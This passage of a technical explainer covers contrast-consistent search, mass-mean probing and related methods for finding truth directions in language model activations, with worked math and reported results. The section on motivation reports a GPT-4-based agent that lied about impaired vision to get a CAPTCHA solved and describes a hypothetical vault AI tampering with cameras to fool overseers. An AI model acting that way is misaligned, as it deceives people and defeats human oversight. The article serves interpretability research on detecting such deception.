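# Contrast-Consistent Search and Mass-Mean Probing: Finding Truth Directions in Language Models

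## Activations, linear probes and what counts as supervision

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) and mass-mean probing are two methods for finding a direction in a language model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, and Marks and Tegmark (2023) introduced mass-mean probing in *The Geometry of Truth*. Neither method changes the model. A researcher runs statements through it, stores some of its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output), and looks for a pattern in them that tracks truth. CCS does this without labels for which statements are true, while mass-mean probing needs those labels but then takes little more than two averages and a subtraction. Researchers have since disputed whether the resulting directions track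 truth or something correlated with it in the data.

### What an activation is

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, works on text cut into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update at layer l as

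h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the vector for one token after layer l. This vector is called an activation, or in many papers a hidden state. The term a(l) comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and f(l) comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Each layer adds these terms to the existing vector. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

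Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model studied in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and produces one activation per token at each layer. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 activations to choose from, each consisting of 4,096 numbers.

Most studies use the activation at the last token. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can hold information from the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark use the full stop that ends each statement. When they used the last word instead, the main variation in the activations sometimes reflected the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

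The choice of layer is less settled. Burns and colleagues used the last layer by default, although the middle layers gave better results for two of their six models. Marks and Tegmark used layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model from Meta. Poulis and colleagues found that no single layer was best for everything. Simple facts about cities became separable in the early to middle layers, and arithmetic only much later. A model therefore has a candidate truth direction at each layer rather than a single one for the whole model.

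### From a vector to a score

Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they worked with image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe takes a measurement and has no effect on the model. It consists of a direction θ, with as many entries as the activation, and a single number b, the bias. For an activation x it computes

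p(x) = σ(θ · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product θ · x multiplies the matching entries of θ and x and adds the results, which projects x onto θ and scales the projection by θ's length. Adding the bias moves the zero point. The sigmoid function σ then maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 usually counts as true.

Suppose that activations had only two entries, that "The city of Paris is in France" produced (3, 1), and that "The city of Paris is in Japan" produced (1, 2). Take a probe with θ = (2, −1) and b = −2. The statement about France gets 2×3 − 1×1 − 2 = 3, which the sigmoid turns into 0.95. The one about Japan gets 2×1 − 1×2 − 2 = −2, which becomes 0.12. Another statement with activation (4, 3) would also get 3, because the step from (3, 1) to (4, 3) is at right angles to θ. The probe's output depends only on an activation's position along θ,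 which is one dimension out of 4,096 in a model with activations of that size, so the choice of θ matters a great deal.

Many studies, including those by Marks and Tegmark and by Poulis and colleagues, first subtract the average activation from every x. This centres the data on zero, so the probe doesn't need b.

Logistic regression is the standard way to pick θ. It needs a label for each statement, and its loss is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. The statement about France, which is labelled "true" and has a score of 0.95, gives a loss of about 0.05. If it were labelled "false", the loss would be about 3. An optimiser adjusts θ and b to minimise the average loss. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio point out, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a local minimum. The probe can still overfit, because with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred statements, some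 direction will nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. Accuracy should therefore be measured on statements that were not used for fitting. Even then, it only indicates whether information about truth is present at that point in the model, and the model may not use that information.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Jeffrey Elman used it in 1991, long before transformers, on the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B along the top two components, true and false statements separated visibly. However, they had built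 each dataset so that little besides truth varied within it. If half the statements had been in French, the first component would probably have captured language instead. PCA finds truth only when truth is salient, where a feature's salience is how much of the variation in the data it accounts for.

### Why researchers look past the output

Asking a model whether a statement is true can be unreliable because, according to Burns and colleagues, training objectives do not always favor true answers. A model trained to imitate human text may reproduce common misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. Truth is still useful for many tasks, so the same training may lead a model to represent it internally. Marks and Tegmark cite a case in which a GPT-4-based agent got a person to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have impaired vision. Its private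 scratchpad included the reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

In that incident, a reader of the scratchpad could spot the lie. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), of the Alignment Research Center, consider cases in which nobody can. They imagine an AI that runs a vault containing a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out one whose predicted footage people like. Some sequences would tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake, and the footage would still look fine. But to predict that footage correctly, the AI has to represent the tampering in some form. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting such information out of the AI.

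The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation, on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in that training. The "direct translator" converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers differ only where people would be fooled, and nobody can reliably label those cases. Any labelling mistakes in the easy cases make training favour the human simulator.

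This is why a method that needs no labels is attractive, and Burns and colleagues make the link themselves. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that holds in the worst case, whereas Burns and colleagues wanted to see how far they could get with the models of 2022.

Measurements conflict on how often a model's activations hold an answer that its output lacks. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a given book or who married whom, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations to rank right answers above wrong ones, and compared its rankings with those from the models' output probabilities. The classifier did better on all three models, with an average relative improvement of 40% (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9%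 of the questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 make the gap between probes and model outputs look smaller. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-0.6B whether conclusions followed from premises. It answered yes all 1,200 times, and half of those answers were wrong. A linear probe on its activations scored valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time. The difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" also ranked them correctly 89% of the time, so much of the information the probe found was available in the output scores too. The model always answered yes because these differences all lay on the "yes" side of the cut-off, and moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For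 the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, the probe's lead over the output scores shrank to less than one percentage point.

In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested the direction between the average activations of correct and incorrect answers, which is the kind of direction mass-mean probing uses. They estimated it from 50 labelled questions in each of 12 models. On three benchmarks of ordinary knowledge, the direction did worse than the best reading of the output in every model, by 3.4 to 26 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, it beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41 points, but had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B.

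Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, so a misplaced cut-off cannot explain their result. Their questions were open-ended and often obscure, which may account for some of the difference. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, though, a careful reading of the output recovers at least as much as a simple direction does. The case for using activations is strongest where imitation makes the output less truthful, as on TruthfulQA. All of these experiments had an answer key, which the vault lacks, so they are only indirect evidence about it.

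### Two meanings of "supervised"

Burns and colleagues call CCS unsupervised, and Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing "optimization-free", but the two terms describe different properties. "Supervised" can mean that a method uses truth labels or that it fits its direction by minimising a classification loss. Mass-mean probing uses truth labels without minimising such a loss.

| Method | Uses truth labels? | Minimises a loss? |
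|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | Yes, a classification loss |
| Mass-mean probing | Yes | No, it subtracts one average from another |
| CCS | No | Yes, a loss of its own |
| PCA on pair differences | No | No, it takes the direction of greatest variance |

The two label-free methods work on contrast pairs: the same question with "Yes" attached in one text and "No" in the other, so that one text is true and the other false. The CCS loss rewards a probe for giving the two texts opposite and confident scores. PCA on pair differences subtracts one activation from the other within each pair and takes the top principal component of the results. (PCA does maximise something, namely variance, but standard linear algebra gives the answer directly, without a step-by-step search.)

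Whether a method uses labels matters for eliciting latent knowledge, because a probe trained on labels inherits their errors. This applies to both logistic regression and mass-mean probing, even though mass-mean probing is simpler. The direction a method finds also depends on whether it minimises a classification loss. Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression, which does, can find a direction tilted away from the one that represents truth if the tilt separates the labelled examples better.

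Giving up labels reduces accuracy. Burns and colleagues (2022) found that CCS averaged 71.2% across ten datasets and five models, compared with 83.7% for logistic regression on the same activations. They treat the logistic regression result as a ceiling. Label-free methods still need human input. Someone has to write the contrast pairs and decide which end of the resulting axis represents true, since neither the CCS loss nor PCA determines that.

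### What "true" means in these studies

Marks and Tegmark define truth most narrowly, as the factual correctness of a clear declarative statement, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four" (true) or "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false). They do not count a question followed by its answer as a statement.

Honesty, unlike truth, depends on whether an output matches what the model represents, so a model can output a falsehood without being dishonest if it is mistaken. Following instructions is different from both. If a prompt asks for an incorrect answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, it has complied, but the statement is still false.

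Other studies are less strict about what counts as true. Burns and colleagues accept any question with two mutually exclusive answers, including sums and review classification, so a "true" text in their data may be a film review followed by the correct label, "positive". Poulis and colleagues count a statement as true when the dataset labels it true. They also distinguish their subject from research on whether a model's own answers are correct. The two subjects may overlap, since the direction Armstrong and colleagues fitted on TruthfulQA also worked on plain true-or-false statements without refitting.

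The labels record facts about the world, whereas probing is meant to find what a model represents as true. Marks and Tegmark align the two by choosing statements that their models very likely get right. They acknowledge that their data therefore cannot distinguish a direction for "true" from one for "widely believed" or "uncontroversial", since nearly everyone who knows the subject agrees about which country a city is in. Separating these would require statements on which popular belief is mistaken, and for those it is much harder to be confident in advance what the model represents.

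## How contrast-consistent search builds a probe from unlabelled pairs

Instead of labels, CCS uses the rule that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, regardless of which one it is. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to follow this rule, but later researchers have disputed that assumption.

### Writing the pairs

In each contrast pair, the text x⁺ has the first answer attached and the text x⁻ has the second. For the film review "I loved this movie.", both texts contain the review and the question whether its sentiment is positive or negative, but x⁺ ends in "positive" and x⁻ ends in "negative". The plus and minus signs only record which answer the text contains. For a hostile review, x⁻ would be the true text. The researcher doesn't need to know which text in a pair is true.

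Some tasks have more than two possible answers. DBpedia, for example, is a collection of encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 topics. Burns and colleagues paired the correct topic with one drawn at random from the other 13, shuffled the two, and used "choice 1" and "choice 2" as the answers. Including the correct topic requires an answer key, but the probe never receives information about which topic is correct.

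The researcher then runs both texts through the model and stores the activation at the last token of each. Three of the six models in the 2022 experiments have two halves, an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the output. To get useful encoder activations, Burns and colleagues had to put the question and the answer into the encoder together, because the question alone would have produced identical activations for both texts. For decoder activations, they put the question into the encoder and the answer into the decoder. The choice between the two halves matters a great deal in one of their experiments. They made it without labels, by picking the half that generally gave the lower CCS loss.

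### Why each group loses its own mean

The two texts in a pair differ in both truth and their last word, and the last word can affect the activations much more. Suppose the activations have only two entries, where the first depends on the last word (5 for "Yes", −5 for "No") and the second on truth (1 for true, −1 for false). "Is Paris in France?" gives (5, 1) with "Yes" and (−5, −1) with "No". "Is Paris in Japan?" gives (5, −1) with "Yes" and (−5, 1) with "No".

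A probe with θ = (1, 0) and no bias uses only the first entry. It gives every "Yes" text a score of 0.993 and every "No" text a score of 0.007. The two scores in each pair sum to 1 and one of them is near 0, so the CCS loss is almost zero even though the probe answers "Yes" to every question.

To prevent this, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the x⁺ texts and subtract that mean from each of them, then do the same for the x⁻ texts with their own mean. Writing φ(x) for the activation of text x, the normalised activations are

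φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

In the example, μ⁺ is (5, 0) and μ⁻ is (−5, 0). After the subtraction, the texts about France become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and those about Japan become (0, −1) and (0, 1). The last word has dropped out and only truth remains. Subtracting one common mean would have achieved nothing here, because the average of all four activations is (0, 0). (In practice they also rescale the activations, which they describe as less essential.)

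In real activations, the subtraction removes the average effect of the last word, but that effect may vary from question to question. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) therefore say in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the subtraction only partly removes the difference between the two kinds of text.

The subtraction also depends on each answer being right about half the time. If "Yes" were correct for both questions in the example, both "Yes" texts would have the activation (5, 1), and subtracting their mean would leave (0, 0). This would remove truth along with the last word, because every "Yes" text would be true and every "No" text false. If "Yes" were correct for 90% of questions, the truth entry of a true "Yes" text would fall from 1 to 0.2, so most pairs would end up close to zero.

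Burns and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing the answers in their datasets, which again requires knowing the correct answers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that balancing is often impossible where such methods would be most useful. Someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, and can't balance them without knowing which are which. They built datasets with this difficulty and two others, and every existing method they tested did significantly worse on them than on ordinary datasets.

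### The two losses

The probe is the linear kind described earlier, p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b), applied to the normalised activations. Burns and colleagues choose θ and b to minimise the sum of two terms, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The confidence loss is the square of the lower score, so it is zero when one of the texts scores 0. Some examples:

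| Score of x⁺ | Score of x⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Scores of 0.9 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation nearly meet the CCS objective. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 would make both probable, and they produce a high loss on both the consistency and confidence terms.

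Neither term is enough alone, because a probe could bring the consistency loss to zero by scoring every text 0.5, or the confidence loss to zero by scoring every text 0. Adding the terms penalizes both solutions. If a probe gives every text the same score k, the total is (2k − 1)² + k², or 5k² − 4k + 1, which is lowest at k = 0.4. A probe can therefore reach a loss of 0.20 without using the activations, and only a lower average loss shows that it has found some structure in the data.

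The best constant is below 0.5 because a score near 0 makes the confidence loss small, but a score near 1 does not. The scores 0.9 and 0.2, which add up to slightly more than 1, have a total loss of 0.05, while their mirror image, 0.8 and 0.1, has a total loss of only 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues see no reason to want this downward bias. Their corrected confidence loss is the square of the smallest of p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). With this version, both pairs have a total loss of 0.02, and the constants 0.4 and 0.6 are equally good. Burns has also written that the original confidence loss "doesn't seem like quite what we want".

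*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) suggests that the confidence loss contributes more to CCS's accuracy than its stated purpose implies. Schouten and Bloem took five datasets on which CCS scored between 87% and 100% with Llama-2-7b, a 2023 model, and removed one term of the loss at a time. With only the confidence loss, in its corrected form, average accuracy ranged from 81% to 100% across the datasets. With only the consistency loss, it ranged from 60% to 70%.

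The confidence loss must do more than stop the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. Without a bias term, the probe can do this if θ shrinks to zero or if θ is orthogonal to every activation in the training data, which is possible when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem prevented both by fixing the length of θ at 1 and discarding the directions in which the training data do not vary, but the consistency loss alone still gave only 58% to 74% accuracy. They trace the confidence loss's additional effect to how much the activations vary along a direction.

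### Fitting the probe and getting an answer

Unlike the logistic regression loss, the CCS loss is not convex, so different starting points can lead an optimiser to different directions. Burns and colleagues start from a random θ of length 1, run the optimiser for 1,000 passes over the data, and repeat the procedure ten times. They keep the run with the lowest loss, which again requires no labels.

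To answer a new question, they write both texts, subtract the group means, and compute the two scores. Both p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) estimate the probability that the first answer is correct. The two estimates rarely agree exactly, since the consistency loss only encourages agreement, so they take the average:

p̃(q) = ½ [p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))]

Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give ½ (0.9 + (1 − 0.2)) = 0.85. This is above 0.5, so the probe predicts the first answer, if a high score means "true".

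### Which side is true?

CCS has a sign ambiguity because its loss does not determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Reversing the signs of θ and b changes every score p into 1 − p. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes a pair with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is 0.01 in both cases. The reversed probe divides the texts into the same two groups but gives the opposite answer to every question, so a probe with 85% accuracy can have the same loss as one with 15% accuracy.

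Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy of both versions on each test set and reported the higher figure. This uses the test labels, but only to choose between the two versions. It also prevents any reported accuracy from falling below 50%. With 400 test questions, the size of most of their test sets, random guessing would average about 52% under this rule. Farquhar and colleagues use randomly chosen probes as their baseline instead of assuming 50%.

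In practice, a handful of trusted labels would be enough to choose the sign. If one version of a probe is right 80% of the time, picking the version that gets more of five labelled questions right will find it about 94% of the time. Later researchers have mostly used labels this way. EleutherAI, a research group that worked on a successor to CCS in 2023, used labelled examples to pick the sign with the higher AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Canavan and colleagues did the same in 2026.

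Burns and colleagues also describe a way to determine a probe's sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" in one group and "Paris is in Japan" in the other. If it has correctly separated them, one statement is true and the other is false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement and joining them with "or" produces a true one. The group where the probe puts the "and" sentence is therefore the false one, and we can identify it without knowing where Paris is.

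This remedy requires the model to represent the truth of compound sentences and a probe fitted on simple ones to score the compounds correctly. Burns and colleagues present it as possible in principle and report no test of it. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a 2023 workshop paper by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. Canavan and colleagues still set the sign with labels in 2026, which suggests that the remedy has not become standard. Researchers have little reason to use it in most experiments, because they need labels anyway to measure accuracy.

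### Accuracy in the 2022 experiments

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models released between 2019 and 2021, using ten datasets. The datasets covered the sentiment of reviews, the topic of a text, whether one passage implies another, the endings of short stories, questions about a passage, and everyday physical reasoning. They sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 for the smallest), used 60% for fitting and 40% for testing, and phrased each task in about nine ways.

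The main comparison was with the model's own zero-shot answers, given without any worked examples in the prompt. The prediction is whichever answer has the higher output probability. Models often lean towards one answer whatever the question, so Burns and colleagues also shifted the cut-off until half of the predictions fell on each side. This calibration raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%. Like subtracting the group means, it takes advantage of the balanced data. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over datasets and phrasings.

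| Model | Calibrated output | CCS | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The averages exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some test examples, which inflated its output accuracy. That is a good reason to exclude it, but T0 is also the model where CCS's accuracy fell furthest below that of the model's output, and including it would shrink CCS's average advantage from 4 points to about 1.

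The advantage is uneven across the other five models as well. T5 gained almost 13 points, while the remaining four gained about 2 on average. T5 and GPT-J had the largest gains, and their outputs were also the closest to guessing. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further to answer questions, gained under 2 points. CCS seems to have helped most where a model's activations held usable information that the model had not learned to express as an answer.

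CCS was less sensitive to the phrasing of the task than calibrated output was. Its accuracy had an average standard deviation of 3.2 points across phrasings of the same dataset, compared with 6.1 for calibrated output. CCS also needed little data, and sometimes reached good accuracy when fitted on a single pair, although the results varied widely between datasets. For that experiment, Burns and colleagues picked the phrasing with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which is another choice that requires labels. A simpler procedure, PCA on the differences within pairs, came within about a point of CCS on average.

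Later work found CCS less dependable than these averages suggest. EleutherAI describes its effectiveness as highly variable across runs, datasets and models, so getting a good probe may take many attempts. Schouten and Bloem measured this variation on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, using nine datasets and 30 random starting points for each. On simple statements about which number is larger, where a city is, or what a Spanish word means, CCS averaged at least 91% accuracy and hardly varied. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it averaged 71% at the answer token, with a standard deviation of 14 points. On RTE and COPA, two of the datasets from the 2022 experiments, it stayed between 48% and 59%, close to chance. Burns and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten, which helps with this variation only if that run also tends to be the most accurate.

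### Transfer between tasks

A probe could score well on one dataset because of something particular to that dataset, such as one answer word being correct more often. To check this, Burns and colleagues fitted CCS on each dataset and tested the resulting probe on each of the others. For most datasets, the transferred probes did about as well as a probe fitted on the test task itself. A probe fitted on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, 0.6 points higher than the average without transfer. Burns and colleagues suggest that the direction is easier to find on easy tasks because right and wrong answers lie further apart in the activations.

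The answer words varied between tasks, from "positive" and "negative" to "yes" and "no" or "choice 1" and "choice 2", so a preference for a particular word can't explain these results. The probes must have used something the tasks have in common. This could be correctness or anything else that distinguishes a fitting answer from an unfitting one in all ten datasets.

Two features of the design made transfer easier. First, Burns and colleagues normalised each dataset separately, so the group means used on a new task came from that task. Applying CCS this way requires a batch of unlabelled pairs from the new task, with roughly balanced answers, before the probe can answer any questions there. Second, they reported the better of the two labellings for each test set. A direction that put true texts on the high side for reviews and on the low side for news topics would therefore count as a success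 on both, even though a user who had chosen the sign using reviews would get most of the news topics wrong.

### When the output is a poor guide

CCS could do well just by recovering what a model was about to output. Burns and colleagues tested this with a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. When no word is missing, the most likely output at each position is the word already there, so the outputs have no obvious use for classifying a review. They made the outputs even less useful by moving the answer from the end of the text to the middle, so that each text stated that the following review expressed a positive or a negative sentiment before giving the review.

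On Amazon reviews, CCS reached 93.7% accuracy with the last token's activation, about the same as in the ordinary set-up. For comparison, a baseline used only the model's output scores at that token. It took the difference between the scores for "positive" and "negative" in each text of a pair, then subtracted one text's difference from the other's. After calibration, this gave 71.6%. The outputs were somewhat informative, but the activation held much more information. The experiment covers one model and one dataset. It is good evidence that CCS does not merely recover the output, but weaker evidence about factual truth, because the task was to match a label to the tone of a review.

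The second test was closer to the motivation for CCS, which is to get correct answers from a model whose output is false. Burns and colleagues placed absurd questions and answers before each task, including one that gave the square root of a banana as 42 and another that put the 1992 Olympics on the moon. A model trained to continue text to match what came before might then give wrong answers even if its activations still held the right ones.

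Among the five models other than T0, only UnifiedQA had a large drop in the accuracy of its calibrated output, from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. For the other four models, output accuracy changed by about 3 points at most, and it rose for two of them. CCS was less steady than the output on DeBERTa, where it lost about 3 points and the output lost less than 1.

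Burns and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced the false answers in the prefix with correct ones, which gives reason to doubt that the prefix misled UnifiedQA in the intended way. It may have lowered accuracy only because it made the input unlike anything in the model's training. They did find some sign of imitation on film reviews, where numbers became much more likely outputs after a prefix that contained several numerical answers. But copying the style of earlier answers is different from giving a false answer while representing the true one, and only the latter would show that CCS can recover a truth missing from the model's output.

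The result also depended on which part of the model the activations came from. The figures for CCS on UnifiedQA come from the encoder. In the decoder, which produces the output, the prefix reduced CCS accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the output. Logistic regression on UnifiedQA was as steady as CCS, at 89.8% without the prefix and 90.1% with it. This suggests that the robustness came from the encoder's activations, which either method could use, and not from the search for consistency. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that actively lie, because in 2022 they knew of no existing evaluation for this.

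## What the search rewards in practice: directions of high variance

CCS combines contrast pairs with a loss that rewards opposite and confident scores within each pair. Keeping the pairs but replacing the loss with something simpler helps show which matters more. Burns and colleagues tried this in 2022 with two simpler methods, and average accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

### Keeping the pairs and dropping the loss

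Both methods subtract one normalised activation from the other within each pair, which leaves one vector per question:

c = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)

Anything the question contributes equally to both activations cancels, so truth should account for most of what remains. In the earlier example with two-entry activations, c is (0, 2) for the question about France and (0, −2) for the one about Japan. All the variation lies along the second entry, so PCA returns that direction. The sign of each question's projection onto it gives the answer.

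Burns and colleagues point out a weakness in relying on variance. Someone could double a model's activations along one direction and halve the weights that later layers apply to it. The output would stay the same, but PCA would now favour that direction. Their other method, bimodal salience search, avoids this by looking for a direction along which the vectors c form two tight groups, one on each side of zero. It minimises

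(variance of the projections below 0 + variance of those above 0) / variance of all projections

Projections of −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1 give a ratio of about 0.02, while −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 give 0.4. This method would choose the direction that produces the first set. PCA would choose the direction that produces the second, because that set has higher total variance (1.25 against 1.01).

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the same datasets and phrasings as the 2022 results for CCS.

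| Model | CCS | PCA | Two-cluster search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1 | 65.7 | 63.6 |
| DeBERTa | 78.5 | 77.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-J | 61.7 | 60.8 | 61.9 |
| T5 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.4 |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.0 |
| T0 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 79.0 |
| Mean without T0 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 70.2 |

Burns and colleagues put the standard error of such averages at no more than about 0.8 points, so a one-point gap is weak evidence that the loss helps. T0 is a partial exception, because PCA scored 12 points below CCS on it. T0's inflated output accuracy is less of a reason to exclude it when comparing one probe with another. Including it widens PCA's average gap to about 3 points, but the two-cluster search stays within a point of CCS.

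CCS also uses only c when it answers a question, as Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) showed in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. It picks the first answer when the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5, which happens exactly when p(x⁺) > p(x⁻). Because the sigmoid is increasing, this is the same as θ · φ̃(x⁺) + b > θ · φ̃(x⁻) + b. The bias cancels, leaving θ · c > 0. PCA applies the same rule with a different θ.

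A CCS probe can therefore answer correctly even when its loss is high. Suppose x⁺ and x⁻ have projections of 5 and 4 in one pair, where x⁺ is true, and −5 and −4 in another, where x⁻ is true. No threshold separates the true texts (5 and −4) from the false ones (4 and −5), and both texts in each pair fall on the same side of zero. But subtracting the projection of x⁻ from that of x⁺ gives 1 and −1, and the signs show which text is true in each pair.

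Something like this happens in real models. Fry and colleagues fitted CCS to UnifiedQA on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The scores were more confident with encoder activations than with decoder activations, but accuracy was only 52% for the encoder, compared with 98% for the decoder. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, a blog post from March 2023, reports that the CCS loss on held-out questions sometimes exceeded 0.20, the loss a probe gets by scoring every text 0.4, but that many of these probes were still accurate.

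The same post tried probes with random weights and no training, which averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Reporting the better of the two labellings explains only a little of the gain over chance. The rest makes sense if c varies mostly with truth, because a random direction is almost never exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, and even a slight tilt towards it would then determine the sign of most projections.

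Burns replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still removes four-fifths of the errors, and doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets. The figures from Fry and colleagues support that doubt. In DeBERTa, random probes reached about 81% on film and product reviews. On RTE, which tests whether one passage implies another, they reached 52% to 66%, depending on the model. Across all their models and datasets, random probes averaged 64%, CCS 71% and PCA 73%. Fry and colleagues conclude that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs and that the exact loss is not essential.

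### The two terms inside a variance

PCA's results look less surprising once its objective is written out. Let X be the projection of x⁺ onto θ and Y the projection of x⁻, both before the sigmoid. Subtracting the group means makes X and Y each average zero over the dataset, so X − Y averages zero too, and its variance is simply the average of its square. With E for the average over all pairs,

Var(X − Y) = E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

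The first two terms, E[X²] + E[Y²], are large when the projections lie far from zero, where the sigmoid gives scores close to 0 or 1, so they serve the same purpose as the confidence loss. The last term, −2E[XY], is large when X and Y tend to have opposite signs, which the consistency loss also encourages. EleutherAI used a version of this identity to argue that PCA on contrast pairs is better justified than it first appears.

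The match isn't exact, because PCA depends only on the total. A direction with very large projections can score well even if X and Y usually have the same sign, as long as they differ enough in size.

### Removing one term at a time

Schouten and Bloem removed one term at a time from the CCS loss on Llama-2-7b and found that accuracy fell far more without the confidence term than without the consistency term. On statements that place a city in a country, average accuracy was 99% with both terms, 98% with confidence alone and 70% with consistency alone. They ran this test only on datasets where CCS already worked well, so the results don't show which term matters where CCS fails.

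The consistency term barely penalizes inconsistent projections when they are close to zero. For example, projections of 0.01 and 0.02 are inconsistent because they have the same sign, but the sigmoid turns them into 0.5025 and 0.5050. These add up to 1.0075, which gives a loss of only about 0.00006. Any direction along which the activations barely vary will have a low consistency loss for the same reason, and a space with thousands of dimensions has many such directions.

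The confidence term rules these directions out. If θ has length 1, a projection can be large only when the activation itself is long and θ points roughly along it. Minimising the confidence loss therefore turns θ towards the directions in which the activations spread out most, which are their top principal components. (These are the components of the activations themselves, before any subtraction within pairs.)

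Schouten and Bloem checked this on film reviews using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.01. Directions fitted with only the confidence term had an average similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component. Directions fitted with only the consistency term had almost no overlap with the top components, and those from full CCS fell between the two.

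High variance helps accuracy partly because of how researchers write the pairs. If the two texts in a pair differ in little besides truth, truth is likely to be among the larger sources of variation. But the search still favors high-variance directions in datasets where truth is a minor source.

### Consistency relative to size

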